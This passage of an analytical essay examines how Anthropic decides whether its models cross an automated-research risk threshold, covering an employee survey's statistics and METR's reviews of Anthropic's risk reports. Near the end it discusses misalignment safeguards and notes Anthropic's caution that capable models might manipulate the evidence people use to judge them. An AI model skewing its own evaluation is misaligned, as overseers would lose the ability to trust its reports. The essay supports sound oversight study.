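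Nobody can recount the survey by premises, because neither Anthropic's statement nor METR's review gives separate totals for the abilities that the job requires. A recount could reverse the result. Suppose the job requires three abilities, and each of the 16 employees doubts that the model has one of them but accepts the other two. If six employees doubt the first ability, five doubt the second and five doubt the third, majorities of 10 to 6, 11 to 5 and 11 to 5 accept all three. Premise-based voting would then find a crossing that all 16 employees reject. If all 16 doubted the same ability instead, both procedures would give "not crossed". The survey result would be "none of the participants" in both cases, but in the second case Anthropic would know which single improvement could turn the model into a replacement researcher.

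In an earlier survey, in 2025, Anthropic asked seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of them thought the model could do this kind of work. The rise from none out of seven to five out of sixteen may not reflect a real change in opinion, because the samples are so small. If 31 per cent of the staff had already leaned towards "yes" in 2025, a random sample of seven would have included none of them about 7 per cent of the time.

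### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the risk report. In METR's own tests, the model had seemed incapable of research in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous branch of science. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes and some results from monitoring the pace of its research, which also supported this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the published report.

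METR graded the main steps of Anthropic's argument separately:

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | Problems with the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Significant | Yes |

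So METR accepted the premise and the conclusion, but not the step from one to the other. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction of research. The work would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but it wanted the report to include an argument for this, which it lacked.

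If METR and Anthropic were a panel of two, their vote on the conclusion would be unanimous. The record would omit METR's doubt about the middle step, which matters most for later models. A model could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, and the February argument would then give no protection. Anthropic's current threshold covers that case through its condition about doubled progress.

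### How Anthropic decides now

Anthropic has changed how it reports on thresholds since the survey. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company has moved away from ruling capabilities in or out and towards assessing overall risk. Risk reports now cover all the company's main models together, while system cards cover one new model each. But whether the rules on outside review and on delaying development apply still depends on a yes-or-no verdict on the automated research threshold.

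In its next full assessment, the August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again found that its models had not met the threshold. According to a summary of the reasoning by the investment site Webull, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

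Outsiders learn more from this than from the February survey, because it gives the company's position on something close to one of the premises. The premise is about the rate of progress, which may not double even when research goes twice as fast. So a company that thinks its research is going less than twice as fast has a reason to reject the premise, at least if no other source of progress has grown.

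Anthropic also raised its estimate of a different risk, that models will act against people's intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The report on that risk includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic cautions in its policy that, once AI can automate research, AI systems might manipulate the evidence people use to judge them. A favourable review from Claude should therefore carry less weight as Claude improves, though an AI reviewer may well notice errors that tired colleagues miss.

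When Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated research threshold, it relied on the progress it expected, not on any existing model. A survey like February's is less suited to a verdict that depends on a forecast. Employees can report what a model does for them today, but few are well placed to judge how fast the whole company will progress over the next year.

### Two reviews of the August report

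METR reviewed two parts of the August report and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion on both, partly for its own reasons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. By contrast, when METR reviewed the February report, it accepted that the model was below the threshold but doubted that this made the risk low.

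That isn't a contradiction, since a threshold meant as an early warning should be crossed before a catastrophe becomes likely. But reporting only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would leave out the disagreement that affects the company's promises. Anthropic's stricter rules depend on whether the threshold has been crossed, not on whether the company rates the overall risk as low.

The other review dealt with misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident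 that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The argument that the risk from misalignment is low holds if any one of three claims is true. Either the models can't do serious harm undetected, or they have no tendency to, or safeguards would stop them. Anthropic argues for all three in its report, while METR relied mainly on the first. That difference may not matter for the July models, but it will for stronger ones. Each increase in capability weakens METR's reason for agreeing, so Anthropic can't carry that agreement over to its next model as it could if the safeguards had convinced METR.

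METR's access and its freedom to publish also varied. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews of the February report and of the misalignment section, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. For the November work on automated research, METR had much wider access, and Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see how METR voted and roughly what kinds of evidence it used, but they can't check most of that evidence.
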